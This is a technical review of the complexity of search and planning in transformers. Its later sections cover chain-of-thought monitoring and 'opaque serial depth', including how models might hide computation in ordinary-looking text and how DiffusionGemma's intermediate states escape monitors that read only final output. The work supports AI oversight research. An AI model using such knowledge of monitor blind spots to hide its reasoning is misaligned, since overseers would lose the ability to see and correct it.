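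Planning can evaluate a circuit. Let each gate be a state. At an OR gate the planner chooses which of the two inputs to move to, and at an AND gate a fair coin flip determines the move. Reaching an input bit gives a reward equal to that bit. For "(x or y) and z" with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, the coin flip leads either to z, which gives 1, or to the OR gate, where the planner chooses x and also gets 1, so the expected reward is 1. If z is 0, it drops to 1/2. In general, the best expected reward is 1 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. If the circuit has NOT gates, one can first move them all down to the input bits, which at most doubles the number of gates.

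Squaring fails here because the state at the halfway point isn't known in advance. The second half of the plan must cover every state that chance might lead to, and the best first half depends on how good those continuations are. With two actions and ten states, there are 2 plans for a single step from a given state, 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 for two steps and 2^91 for ten. Another shortcut might exist, but the completeness result is a reason to doubt it, since a shortcut for this problem would work for every problem in P.

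### Approximate plans and short descriptions

Approximate planning can be much easier. Suppose a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. Stopping after T rounds then changes the total reward by at most γ^T times the maximum possible total. Getting the error below 1% takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99, regardless of the number of states. For a fixed γ and a fixed tolerance, constant-depth majority circuits can therefore find the approximate values, and the search fits in a single pass even as inputs grow.

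This doesn't contradict the P-completeness result, because the rewards that encode a circuit can be extremely close together. If only one outcome of 20 coin tosses leads to the circuit's only zero, the best expected reward is about one millionth below 1, a difference far smaller than a tolerance of 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, because planning is P-complete, a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. This inference is reasonable for exact plans over long horizons. It is weaker for a planner that discounts the future and accepts a small loss, which might still worry a designer.

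Liu and colleagues state a theorem that for certain specially constructed decision processes, every approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Such a process might have states that each describe a circuit, and give a reward only for naming the circuit's output. A policy that did well from every starting state would have to evaluate circuits. The difficulty would then be in carrying out the policy, whereas for Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis it is in finding one.

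The results so far assume that the input lists every state, but some problems have much shorter descriptions. A network of 20 queues, each with up to nine customers, has 10^20 states, yet its description fits on one page. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proved that finding the best way to run such networks is complete for exponential time. As with chess on growing boards, it follows that no chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

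If the planner sees only part of the current state, planning from a full list of states is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that planning problems range from highly parallel classes such as NL up to exponential space, depending on how one represents the process and what kind of policy one allows. The claim that the model cannot plan in one pass is therefore too vague to be true or false.

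### Linear programming, greedy choice and hill climbing

Linear programming searches for the point that gives the best value of a weighted sum while meeting a list of linear constraints. If the permitted region has corners and a best point exists, at least one corner is a best point. With 30 unknowns between 0 and 1 and no other constraints, there are 2^30 corners. The standard simplex method moves from one corner to a better neighbour, so each step depends on the last. Reiss and colleagues proved that every problem in P can be rewritten as a linear program. Linear programming can also be solved in polynomial time, so it is P-complete. Approximation helps less here, since Maria Serna proved in 1991 that approximating linear programming is also P-complete.

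Greedy search makes one choice at a time and never reverses it. Suppose a host goes through a list of 1,024 people and invites each one unless that person has quarrelled with someone already invited. If each person has quarrelled only with their neighbours on the list, the host invites every second person, and each decision depends on the one before.

This rule can also evaluate circuits. The host invites a person exactly when none of that person's earlier opponents was invited, so each person acts as a gate that outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. Any circuit can be built from such gates, so deciding whether the host invites the last person is P-complete.

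If the host only wants a group without quarrels that nobody else could join without starting one, the problem is in NC, as is pairing off dancers. The greedy group is one valid answer, but parallel methods can find a different one in far fewer rounds. Whether a depth limit rules out "greedy search" therefore depends on whether the user needs the exact greedy result or any result of the same quality.

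Hill climbing starts with one candidate and keeps making small changes that raise its score. For example, a host might seat guests at two tables and move one person at a time, as long as each move increases the number of quarrelling pairs who sit apart. Thirty guests form 435 pairs, so the climb ends after at most 435 moves. If some quarrels count more than others, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of guests.

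Hill climbing can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Let the candidates be snapshots of a Turing machine, and let the score be the number of steps completed. The only improvement is then the machine's next step. Starting 1,024 climbs in parallel gives more chances of a good result but does not shorten any climb.

A process can take many steps without being serial in this sense. Diffusion models, which generate images and sometimes text, start from random noise and refine it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network behind each step stays within TC0, every problem the model solves with high probability is also in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. A fixed number of steps already comes close to the final result, so counting all the steps would overestimate the model's depth. The theorem assumes that the network has learned the refinement steps well and that the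 set of possible solutions does not become more complex as inputs grow.

### Satisfying constraints

Constraint satisfaction means finding values for variables that meet every constraint on a list. With 30 true-or-false variables, there are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 possible assignments. Checking one assignment is easy, and a wide enough circuit could check them all at once in constant depth. With one assignment per position, 131,072 positions are enough for 17 variables. Each additional variable doubles the number of positions needed, so 30 variables need 8,192 times as many.

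The general problem is NP-complete, but restricted constraints can put it in smaller classes:

- **Two variables per constraint, such as "a or b".** This means "if not a, then b" and "if not b, then a". One draws a street for each implication, with two junctions per variable, one for true and one for false. The constraints conflict exactly when some variable has a route from true to false and another back. With 30 variables the map has 60 junctions, so six squarings settle the question.
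- **Rules such as "if a and b, then c".** Starting from the known facts, one keeps adding conclusions until nothing changes or a contradiction appears. With 30 variables this takes at most 30 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem, Horn-clause satisfiability, among the P-complete ones.
- **Any constraint on three variables.** This version is NP-complete, so chains of polynomial length cannot solve it unless P equals NP.

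Sudoku, a constraint problem, is a less clear example of serial depth than Liu and colleagues suggest. The ordinary 9 × 9 grid allows only finitely many puzzles, so complexity theory sets no limit on it and doesn't support their claim that no algorithm can shortcut a hard puzzle. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, but Liu and colleagues note that for problems beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation rather than its serial order.

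### Why a limit on depth or work alone is not enough

A depth limit alone excludes none of these searches, because a large enough lookup table computes any function in constant depth. For 30 input bits, one level of at most 2^30 AND gates feeding a single OR gate is enough, not counting NOT gates on the inputs. All the exclusions above also rely on a width limit.

A limit on total work has the opposite weakness, because long serial plans can be cheap:

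| Procedure | Rounds in sequence | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Game tree with 35 moves and 6 plies | 12 (6 forward, 6 back) | 1.8 billion final positions |
| Testing all assignments of 30 variables | 1 | 1.07 billion assignments |
| Squaring a table for 1,000 junctions | 10 | 10 billion AND operations |
| Breadth-first search, 1,000 junctions and 5,000 streets | Up to 999 | 5,000 streets |
| Planning 1,000 steps ahead with 1,000 states, 2 actions and 10 outcomes per action | 1,000 | 20 million multiplications |

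A cap of 100 million operations excludes the first three procedures but allows the 1,000-step plan. A cap of 100 rounds excludes only the last two, so none of the five fits within both caps.

Even then, a different procedure may fit. To find a route among the 1,000 junctions, one can pick 200 of them at random as hubs and add the start and the destination. Breadth-first searches from all 202 run in parallel for 80 rounds and examine about a million streets. Squaring the resulting 202 × 202 table eight times takes another 66 million operations. The total is 88 rounds and about 67 million operations, which is within both caps, and the method misses an existing route less than 1% of the time. Showing that every familiar procedure breaks a cap therefore doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved within both.

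Language models show a similar difference between depth and work. Liu and colleagues cite results by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, where one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. A token budget that a designer sets to limit cost may therefore allow much deeper search if the model uses it on one chain.

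### What "ruled out" means

A theorem that fixed-depth transformers cannot perform a given search means that no such transformer gives the exact answer on every instance of every size. The proof usually assumes a conjecture, such as that TC0 differs from P. Each transformer must then fail on infinitely many instances, because a circuit could correct a finite number of errors with a small table. But the failures could be rare, and they might all occur on inputs longer than anyone will use.

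Typical instances can be far easier than the worst ones. Suppose each of 1,000 junctions has ten one-way streets to randomly chosen junctions. More than 99% of pairs are at most four streets apart, so two squarings almost always find a route, and a model of small fixed depth would seem good at finding routes. Its limit would show only on maps with long routes. Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their hypothesis, since a parallel method may solve most instances that occur in practice, or give good enough approximate answers.

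For a few problems, including the five cups, random instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. Given any series of shuffles g₁, …, g_n, one can choose random shuffles r₁, …, r_n and replace g₁ with "g₁, then r₁", and each later g_i with "r_(i−1) backwards, then g_i, then r_i". Each combined shuffle is completely random, but all the added shuffles cancel except r_n, which one can undo at the end.

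A model that tracked 90% of random series correctly would therefore be right 90% of the time on disguised versions of any series, and a majority vote over 100 disguises would almost never be wrong. So unless non-uniform TC0 circuits can solve the cup problem, no fixed-depth transformer can track 90% of random series of every length in one pass. A designer worried about a search that usually works needs a result of this kind, which the P-completeness of planning does not provide.

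The table below shows which searches each resource allows. The first two answer columns use Merrill and Sabharwal's results for padded transformers with average hard attention and logarithmic precision, and the last uses their result for chains of polynomial length. "Yes" means suitable weights exist, and "no" has the limited meaning just described.

| Kind of search | One pass | Logarithmic loops | Polynomial chain |
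|---|---|---|---|
| Best of polynomially many candidates, with a scoring rule in TC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game tree with fixed look-ahead and a scoring rule in TC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approximate planning with fixed discounting and tolerance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route on one-way streets; constraints on two variables each | No, if TC0 ≠ NL | Yes | Yes |
| Exact planning without chance, for a polynomial number of steps | No, if TC0 ≠ NL | Yes | Yes |
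| Exact planning with chance, from a full list of states | No, if TC0 ≠ P | No, if NC ≠ P | Yes |
| Linear programming; the exact result of a greedy procedure | No, if TC0 ≠ P | No, if NC ≠ P | Yes |
| Constraints on three variables each | No, if TC0 ≠ NP | No, if TC^1 ≠ NP | No, if P ≠ NP |
| Best control of a queueing network; chess on growing boards | No (proved) | No (proved) | No (proved) |

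## How trained models differ from the theorems

An assessor who applies expressivity theorems to a trained model can overestimate or underestimate it. The model may not have learned a search that suitable weights could carry out, or it may answer well without running the exact search that a theorem rules out.

### Expressible tasks that training misses

Li and colleagues tested their theory in 2024 by training small transformers with one to twelve layers. The tasks were addition modulo 2 (parity) and modulo 7, composing shuffles of five cups, iterated squaring and evaluating random circuits. In iterated squaring, the model repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Starting from 2 with p = 997, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731.

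Each model was trained for a million steps on fresh examples of a single length and tested on examples of that length. The table shows accuracy without a chain of thought, in per cent.

| Task | Short inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 2 (guessing gives 50) | Length 7: 51 with one layer, 100 with two or three | Length 15: 50 at every depth |
| Addition modulo 7 (guessing gives 14) | Length 7: 13 to 15 | Length 127: 14 to 15 |
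| Five-cup shuffles (guessing gives 20) | Three shuffles: 72 with one layer, 100 with more | Six shuffles: 20 to 21 at every depth |
| Iterated squaring | Length 6: 19 with one layer, 57 with nine | Length 126: 11 to 13 |
| Circuit evaluation (guessing gives 50) | Length 7: 100 | Length 63: 62 to 78 |

Chains of thought containing the intermediate results greatly raised accuracy, most of all in shallow models. Such chains also give a model more labels to learn from. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the intermediate results at the input positions without being able to read them back. These models did better than those trained on the answer alone, but on shuffles, squaring and circuits they still did worse than models with a chain.

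The shuffle results match the theory less closely than Li and colleagues think, who consider the match very good. The conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 concerns series of unlimited length, whereas the twelve-layer models failed on six shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal later trained six-layer models that tracked about 23 shuffles in a close relative of the task. Training also failed on both addition tasks, which are in TC0. Iterated squaring has a shortcut when p stays below 1,000, because the results soon repeat. Starting from 2 modulo 7, they alternate between 4 and 2, so counting the squarings is enough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions of the cryptographic conjecture under which squaring is serial. The experiments are good evidence that chains help training, but they provide little evidence about where the limit of a single pass lies.

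Performance on parity depends heavily on the training set-up. Pause tokens helped London and Kanade's two-layer models, and so did removing the causal mask. Without the mask, the models were nearly perfectly accurate on inputs of up to about 200 bits, though again only with extra labels for intermediate results.

### Learning to search a map

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to find routes in a single pass. The input lists a start, a destination and a set of one-way streets that form no loops, and the model must name the next junction on a route. The paper measures a map's difficulty by its lookahead, the length of the route or of the longest rival branch, whichever is shorter. A model that searches fewer steps ahead than this cannot tell the right branch from the wrong one.

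Performance depended heavily on the training maps. Randomly drawn maps mostly have a lookahead of one or two, and a six-layer model trained on 883 million of them did poorly at a lookahead of five. An identical model was nearly perfect after training on maps with evenly distributed lookaheads and no useful shortcuts. When the training maps had lookaheads of at most 12, the model could also solve maps with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

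Saparov and colleagues studied how the successful models worked by changing individual attention weights and input tokens and recording which changes affected the answer. They found that each junction's vector stores the set of junctions reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. This is close to the repeated squaring described earlier, since the distance covered can double with every layer. Six layers could in principle cover 64 steps, but the longest lookahead that fitted into the input was 20. The model therefore had more layers than it needed and often merged smaller sets than it could have, which helps explain why it failed on lookaheads longer than those in its training data.

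Training became less reliable as the maps grew, and the share of eight-layer training runs that learned the task fell towards zero. On maps of up to 31 junctions, larger models did not consistently need less training to learn the task. Chains of thought made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn depth-first search one step at a time. However, these models also struggled on larger maps.

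Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training. That is a broad claim, given that the models in their main experiments used vectors of 16 numbers. They acknowledge that much larger models, looped transformers, or a curriculum of gradually harder maps might change the result.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) partly explain this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine connectivity on maps where no two connected junctions are more than 3^L streets apart, so three layers cover 27 streets. Training on maps within this range pushes the model towards the correct algorithm, while training on larger distances pushes it towards a rule of thumb based on how many streets meet at each junction. When Ye and colleagues removed the out-of-range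 maps, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. Two models with the same number of layers may therefore differ in whether they search the map, so testing one gives little assurance about a version retrained on other data.

### Chains longer than those in training

A transformer with suitable weights can solve any problem in P using a chain of polynomial length, but a trained model has normally learned from chains only up to some maximum length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, a model can reliably generalise to longer chains only on problems in TC0.

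The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier tokens that meet a condition and compare the counts. In the version used here, programs can also look at nearby tokens and use simple position patterns. Earlier work showed that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs if such a program solves the task. Kraus and colleagues prove that if such a program writes the chain of thought, the problem it solves is in TC0. So for a problem outside TC0, there are infinitely many training lengths for which the idealised learner must fail at some longer test length.

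The theorem does not specify how much longer the failing chains have to be. A model trained on chains of 100,000 tokens and capped at 100,000 never has to generalise beyond its training lengths, so the theorem gives no reason to think it stays within TC0. Real training also differs from that of the idealised learner.

Even for problems in TC0, the form of the chain matters. The usual chain for parity lists the parity of each prefix, so the model has to find the next unread bit by its position, which is hard to learn for longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues use a chain that needs only counting. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. It stops there because it has written more tokens than the input has ones.

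The remedy for harder problems has two parts. Each cell of a simulated Turing machine's tape gets its own signpost token, which the model can look up by name. The chain also records each change of value instead of just the new value. Suppose a cell starts blank and the chain records "blank to x", "x to y" and "y to x". The cell has changed to x twice and away from x once, so it now contains x. The model finds this by counting, without having to identify the latest entry. With an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can generalise to longer runs of any Turing machine, and the chain's length is proportional to the input length plus the running time.

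A real model needs only finitely many signposts. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half the number of tokens in the context would be enough, which is 65,536 for a context of 131,072 tokens.

Another experiment used six-layer models with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to length 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. On parity, chains with recorded changes worked at twice the training length, while the usual chain failed. On the five-cup problem, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved accuracy further. These results are for the best three runs of each kind, chosen on validation data that included the longer lengths, so a typical run may do worse.

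### Shortcuts for finite automata

Models can also reach correct answers in far fewer steps than the obvious procedure takes. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2023) calls such solutions shortcuts. It proves that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with about log T layers, and that a constant number of layers is enough for many automata.

One such automaton is a robot in a corridor with cells 0 to 3 that stays in place when it runs into a wall. After three moves to the right, it is in cell 3 wherever it started. If it then moves left twice, it ends in cell 1, so the moves before those five don't affect where it ends. Automata that add modulo a fixed number have a shortcut that uses counting, but tracking the five cups has no constant-depth shortcut unless TC0 equals NC1.

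Ordinary training can find shortcuts, but the learned versions often fail on unusual inputs. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of ones is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time. A model can learn which of these counts are odd and score nearly 100% on such strings, yet fail on a string with 90 ones. High accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore does not show that the model follows the automaton step by step, or that it will be right on unusual inputs.

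### Search done during training

A model can benefit from search without searching when it answers. Developers can run a slow search on many examples and train the model to predict the results. Training stores general patterns from those results in the weights, and the model can then apply them to a new case in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised search because most of the searching happens before the question arrives.

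In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search. The training data contained 15 billion evaluations of moves and positions from 10 million games. Without explicit search, the resulting player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

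The model must have learned regularities that carry over to new positions, because it cannot simply have stored the labels. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights hold about 4.3 billion bits, less than a third of a bit per label. However, it did not match Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues say perfect imitation is still out of reach.

"Without explicit search" describes the program around the network. When the network predicts the value of each legal move, the program still searches one move deep, because it compares those values and picks the best. The phrase also does not rule out that the network looks further ahead internally.

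The results do not conflict with the theorem about chess on growing boards, because that theorem sets no limit for an ordinary board. For a designer worried about strategically good answers, playing strength matters more than the ability to solve chess exactly.

In the route experiments above, the prompt contained every street. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studies models that instead learn the connections from separate training examples and store them in their weights. Grid-like maps, where a junction's coordinates reveal much about what it connects to, are easier to learn than maps with many separate parts. A model that has learned the map may answer a question in one pass without searching for a route, even if the route is long.

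### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined what happens inside a single pass of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network. They selected puzzles that Leela solves, that have one clearly best line of play and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They report three kinds of evidence:

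- **Replacing internal values.** They replaced the values at one square of the board with values from a different position and measured the effect on the chosen move. The destination squares of future moves had unusually large effects.
- **Disabling attention heads.** Some heads carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and disabling them interfered with the choice of the first move.
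- **Reading out a later move.** A simple predictor trained on Leela's internal values named the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The two kinds of intervention are stronger evidence than the predictor's accuracy, because they show that Leela uses information about later moves to choose its move, whereas the accuracy alone would show only that the information is present.

The dispute is over whether this counts as search. Jenner and colleagues would call it search if Leela compared several lines of play, but they looked at only one and did not test for this. They also could not say exactly how the look-ahead works, and their choice of puzzles made them more likely to find it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and uses information about positions up to seven moves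 ahead. How far it looks depends strongly on the position. With 35 options per move, there are about 64 billion sequences of seven moves, so Leela cannot examine them all and would have to select a few promising ones, presumably using learned patterns.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move emerges in Leela's middle layers but the network finally chooses a different one. The paper attributes this to learned priors overriding look-ahead. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead.

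Good play is also ambiguous evidence of planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds a famous king walk from a game by Nigel Short, but a known game is a weak test of planning unless one knows the training data. In a more informative example from the same paper, the network plays a pawn move that traps a rook, but does not play it when one of the opponent's pawns is missing and the trap would fail. The network's choice therefore depends on that pawn, although a learned pattern could depend on it too.

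### What frontier models solve without a chain of thought

For large language models, the most direct measurement is to require an immediate answer. Ryan Greenblatt did this with competition mathematics in Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* (December 2025). He estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every nine months.

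Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so 3.5 minutes is a rough figure. Greenblatt also allowed prompts that repeated the problem several times if this raised a model's score, and repetition partly removes the restriction of causal masking. Models have improved since December 2025, so the figure should not be used as a limit for current ones.

Greenblatt compared this trend with performance on software tasks, where models are allowed to write out their reasoning and the horizon was doubling about every five months. If both trends continued, models with a software horizon of 40 hours would have a horizon of 16 minutes for mathematics without a chain of thought. Each doubling of the software horizon would go with an increase of about 47% in the mathematics horizon. Visible reasoning would then account for a growing share of what models can do, but what they can do without it would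 also keep growing. Redwood Research notes that a change of architecture, such as feeding vectors back into the model instead of tokens, could close the gap at once.

The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its serial depth. Finding an inconspicuous detail in 200,000 words would probably take a person well over an hour, but a model can do it in one pass because most of the work can run in parallel. A mathematics problem that takes a person three minutes may require a long chain of dependent steps or only one familiar trick. Some models also cannot be tested properly without reasoning because their provider offers no way to switch it off, as was the case with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

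### What a test should vary

A test of a real model should vary instance size, depth of dependency and novelty separately, because they usually rise together. For route finding, it could look like this:

| Vary | Keep the same | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 10, 20 or 40 junctions | A lookahead of three steps | Too little width, or trouble finding the relevant streets |
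| Depth: a lookahead of 1 to 20 steps | The number of junctions, and of streets at each one | A limit on how far the model searches |
| Novelty: a well-known map, the same map with new names, a new map | Size and lookahead | Reliance on stored answers |

Randomly drawn maps would hide the effect of depth, because nearly all of them have a short lookahead. The number of streets at each junction must stay the same, because a model may be using that number as a rule of thumb. Changing the names tests novelty only mildly, since the model may still recognise the structure. A changed rule, such as a ban on left turns or a new move for a chess piece, is harder to prepare for.

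For the five-cup problem, the random disguise described earlier makes every test series new and as hard as the hardest series. Tests with three or four cups are a useful comparison because the input is about as long but the task is in TC0. If a model fails as often on four cups as on five, the conjectured limit on a single pass does not explain the failures.

A designer who wants to show that a model lacks a search also has to try training the model to do it. In the small models described here, balanced examples, labels for intermediate results, blank positions, and training on maps within the model's range each turned failure into success. If a model still fails after such attempts, that gives some assurance that similar training methods would fail too, but not that other methods would.

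## Counting the serial steps in an actual system

An assessor usually has one model with a known number of layers and a maximum input length. For that model, the useful quantity is the number of operations that must run one after another, rather than a growth rate. Most work on such counts comes from researchers who want to keep a model's reasoning readable, so they count only the steps people cannot see.

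### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring the chain of thought because a transformer's results can return to its first layer only through a generated token. One pass can therefore run only as many serial steps as its layers allow. If a task needs more, the model has to pass intermediate results through tokens, where people can read them.

The argument covers only tasks that need many serial steps, not every task that takes a person a long time. It also shows only that information passes through the text, and the text could carry a hidden meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer can in theory hide a computation in ordinary-looking text, and expect deliberate training would eventually produce a model that does so. They also cite experiments in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on tasks they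 could do only with a chain of thought.

### Opaque serial depth

Layer count is an imprecise measure of how much a model can do between two readable tokens. People disagree about whether normalisation is its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count the gates along the longest path of a circuit.

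Each wire in their circuits carries a whole number or fraction, stored in a fixed number of bits. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. It may also apply a function to a single number, if a Taylor series can approximate each piece of the function. Every gate counts as one step. Adding k numbers in pairs takes log₂ k steps, rounded up. These gates differ from the majority gates in the TC0 proof, so the step counts cannot be compared with the depth of 3,123 calculated earlier for an 80-layer model.

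The depth of a network with S parameters is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in S. The size condition again excludes lookup tables, which have a depth of about n and a size exponential in n for n input numbers. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the tables below, takes up to 32,768 tokens with 1,152 numbers each, or about 38 million numbers. A lookup table would be far deeper than the model, so the condition makes no difference here. It matters for designs that could run billions of hidden steps, because without it a lookup table would make them count as shallow.

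The opaque serial depth of a computation is the greatest depth of any stretch between points that people can read, such as the input and output tokens. In a standard language model, every generated token is a readable point, so the opaque serial depth of an answer is the depth of its last and longest forward pass, however many tokens the answer has.

### A small network counted by hand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

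| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work in parallel, so a layer of four adds no more steps than a layer of one. If people could read the values leaving the first hidden layer, the longest stretch they couldn't read would be the remaining 4 + 3 = 7 steps, so the opaque serial depth would fall from 9 to 7.

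Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network is probably infeasible, so in practice one counts the steps on the longest path through the circuit formed by the network's own operations. This count is an upper bound on the depth, because another circuit might compute the function in fewer steps.

### The Gemma 3 models

Gemma 3 is a family of language models whose weights Google has published. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the serial steps in four of them by hand and wrote a program that counts them automatically. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the context. The last two columns are for the maximum context length, which is about 32,000 tokens for the 1B model and 128,000 for the others.

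| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | At maximum length | Automatic count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens. Each takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward block, 68 for four normalisations and 2 for adding results back to the input. The other four layers attend to the whole context of T tokens and take 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each. Looking up the input tokens, a final normalisation and computing the output scores add 48 steps. Doubling the context adds only eight steps, because it affects just four layers and each needs one more step in each of two sums.

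The automatic count is about 28% too high because the program follows the code as written. Suppose a layer multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. The program counts one step for the multiplications, three for the sum and one for the constant. A person would include the constant as a seventh number in the sum, which would still take three steps. The program takes seconds, while a careful count by hand can take hours.

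Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. The model has 91 billion parameters and uses 11 billion per token. The program counted 4,096 steps for it, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth, but the two models also differ in other ways. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers instead of 48 and a simpler layer design. Its figure is also for a shorter context, 512 tokens, although by the hand formula this accounts for only about 128 steps of the difference.

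*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, got the opposite result with the same program. The program counted 21,235 steps for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts. The first count included a sorting operation that groups tokens by expert to save time and is then undone. The sorting doesn't affect the model's answer, so it adds nothing to the true depth. An automatic count for a mixture-of-experts model therefore needs checking by hand.

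### How depth grows in other designs

The same method shows how depth grows in different designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of each vector, T the number of tokens and K the number of continuous thoughts, the internal vectors that some models feed back in place of tokens. The growth rates come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and omit constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
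|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous thoughts, if nobody can read them | K · L (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If Gemma 3 1B wrote 1,000 continuous thoughts before answering, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A model with a memory that stores internal vectors has no such limit, because it can read an item, process it further and write it back any number of times.

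The recurrent row applies only if the updates have to happen one at a time. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a design that normally updates a hidden state token by token, has a mathematically equivalent parallel version. As with the cup shuffles, the updates can be combined in far fewer rounds than there are tokens. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, even when the software runs the updates one by one.

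### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

The count depends heavily on which points one marks as readable. DiffusionGemma, which is based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, is an example. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and an additional vector for each position, which is an average of all the token vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

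Engels and colleagues calculated the depth at a context length of 256,000 tokens under both assumptions:

| Assumption about the states between revisions | Bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot read them | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| People can read them | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions. In normal use the model stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

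To find out which assumption is better, Engels and colleagues restricted the extra vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so the rest of the information was not necessary for these tests. They then compared the remaining tokens with the final text on 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or closely resembled a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, so most were early guesses at the answer. Monitors that read the final output did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

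But the final text can leave out a step that the model needed. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. So the figure of 23,571 doesn't describe what a monitor can see unless someone records and reads the intermediate states, which Engels and colleagues say would make monitoring considerably more expensive.

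Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth because its extra vectors have no built-in human meaning. They welcome attempts to interpret them but doubt that interpretation will replace readable reasoning, especially in larger models.

### A definition that works before training

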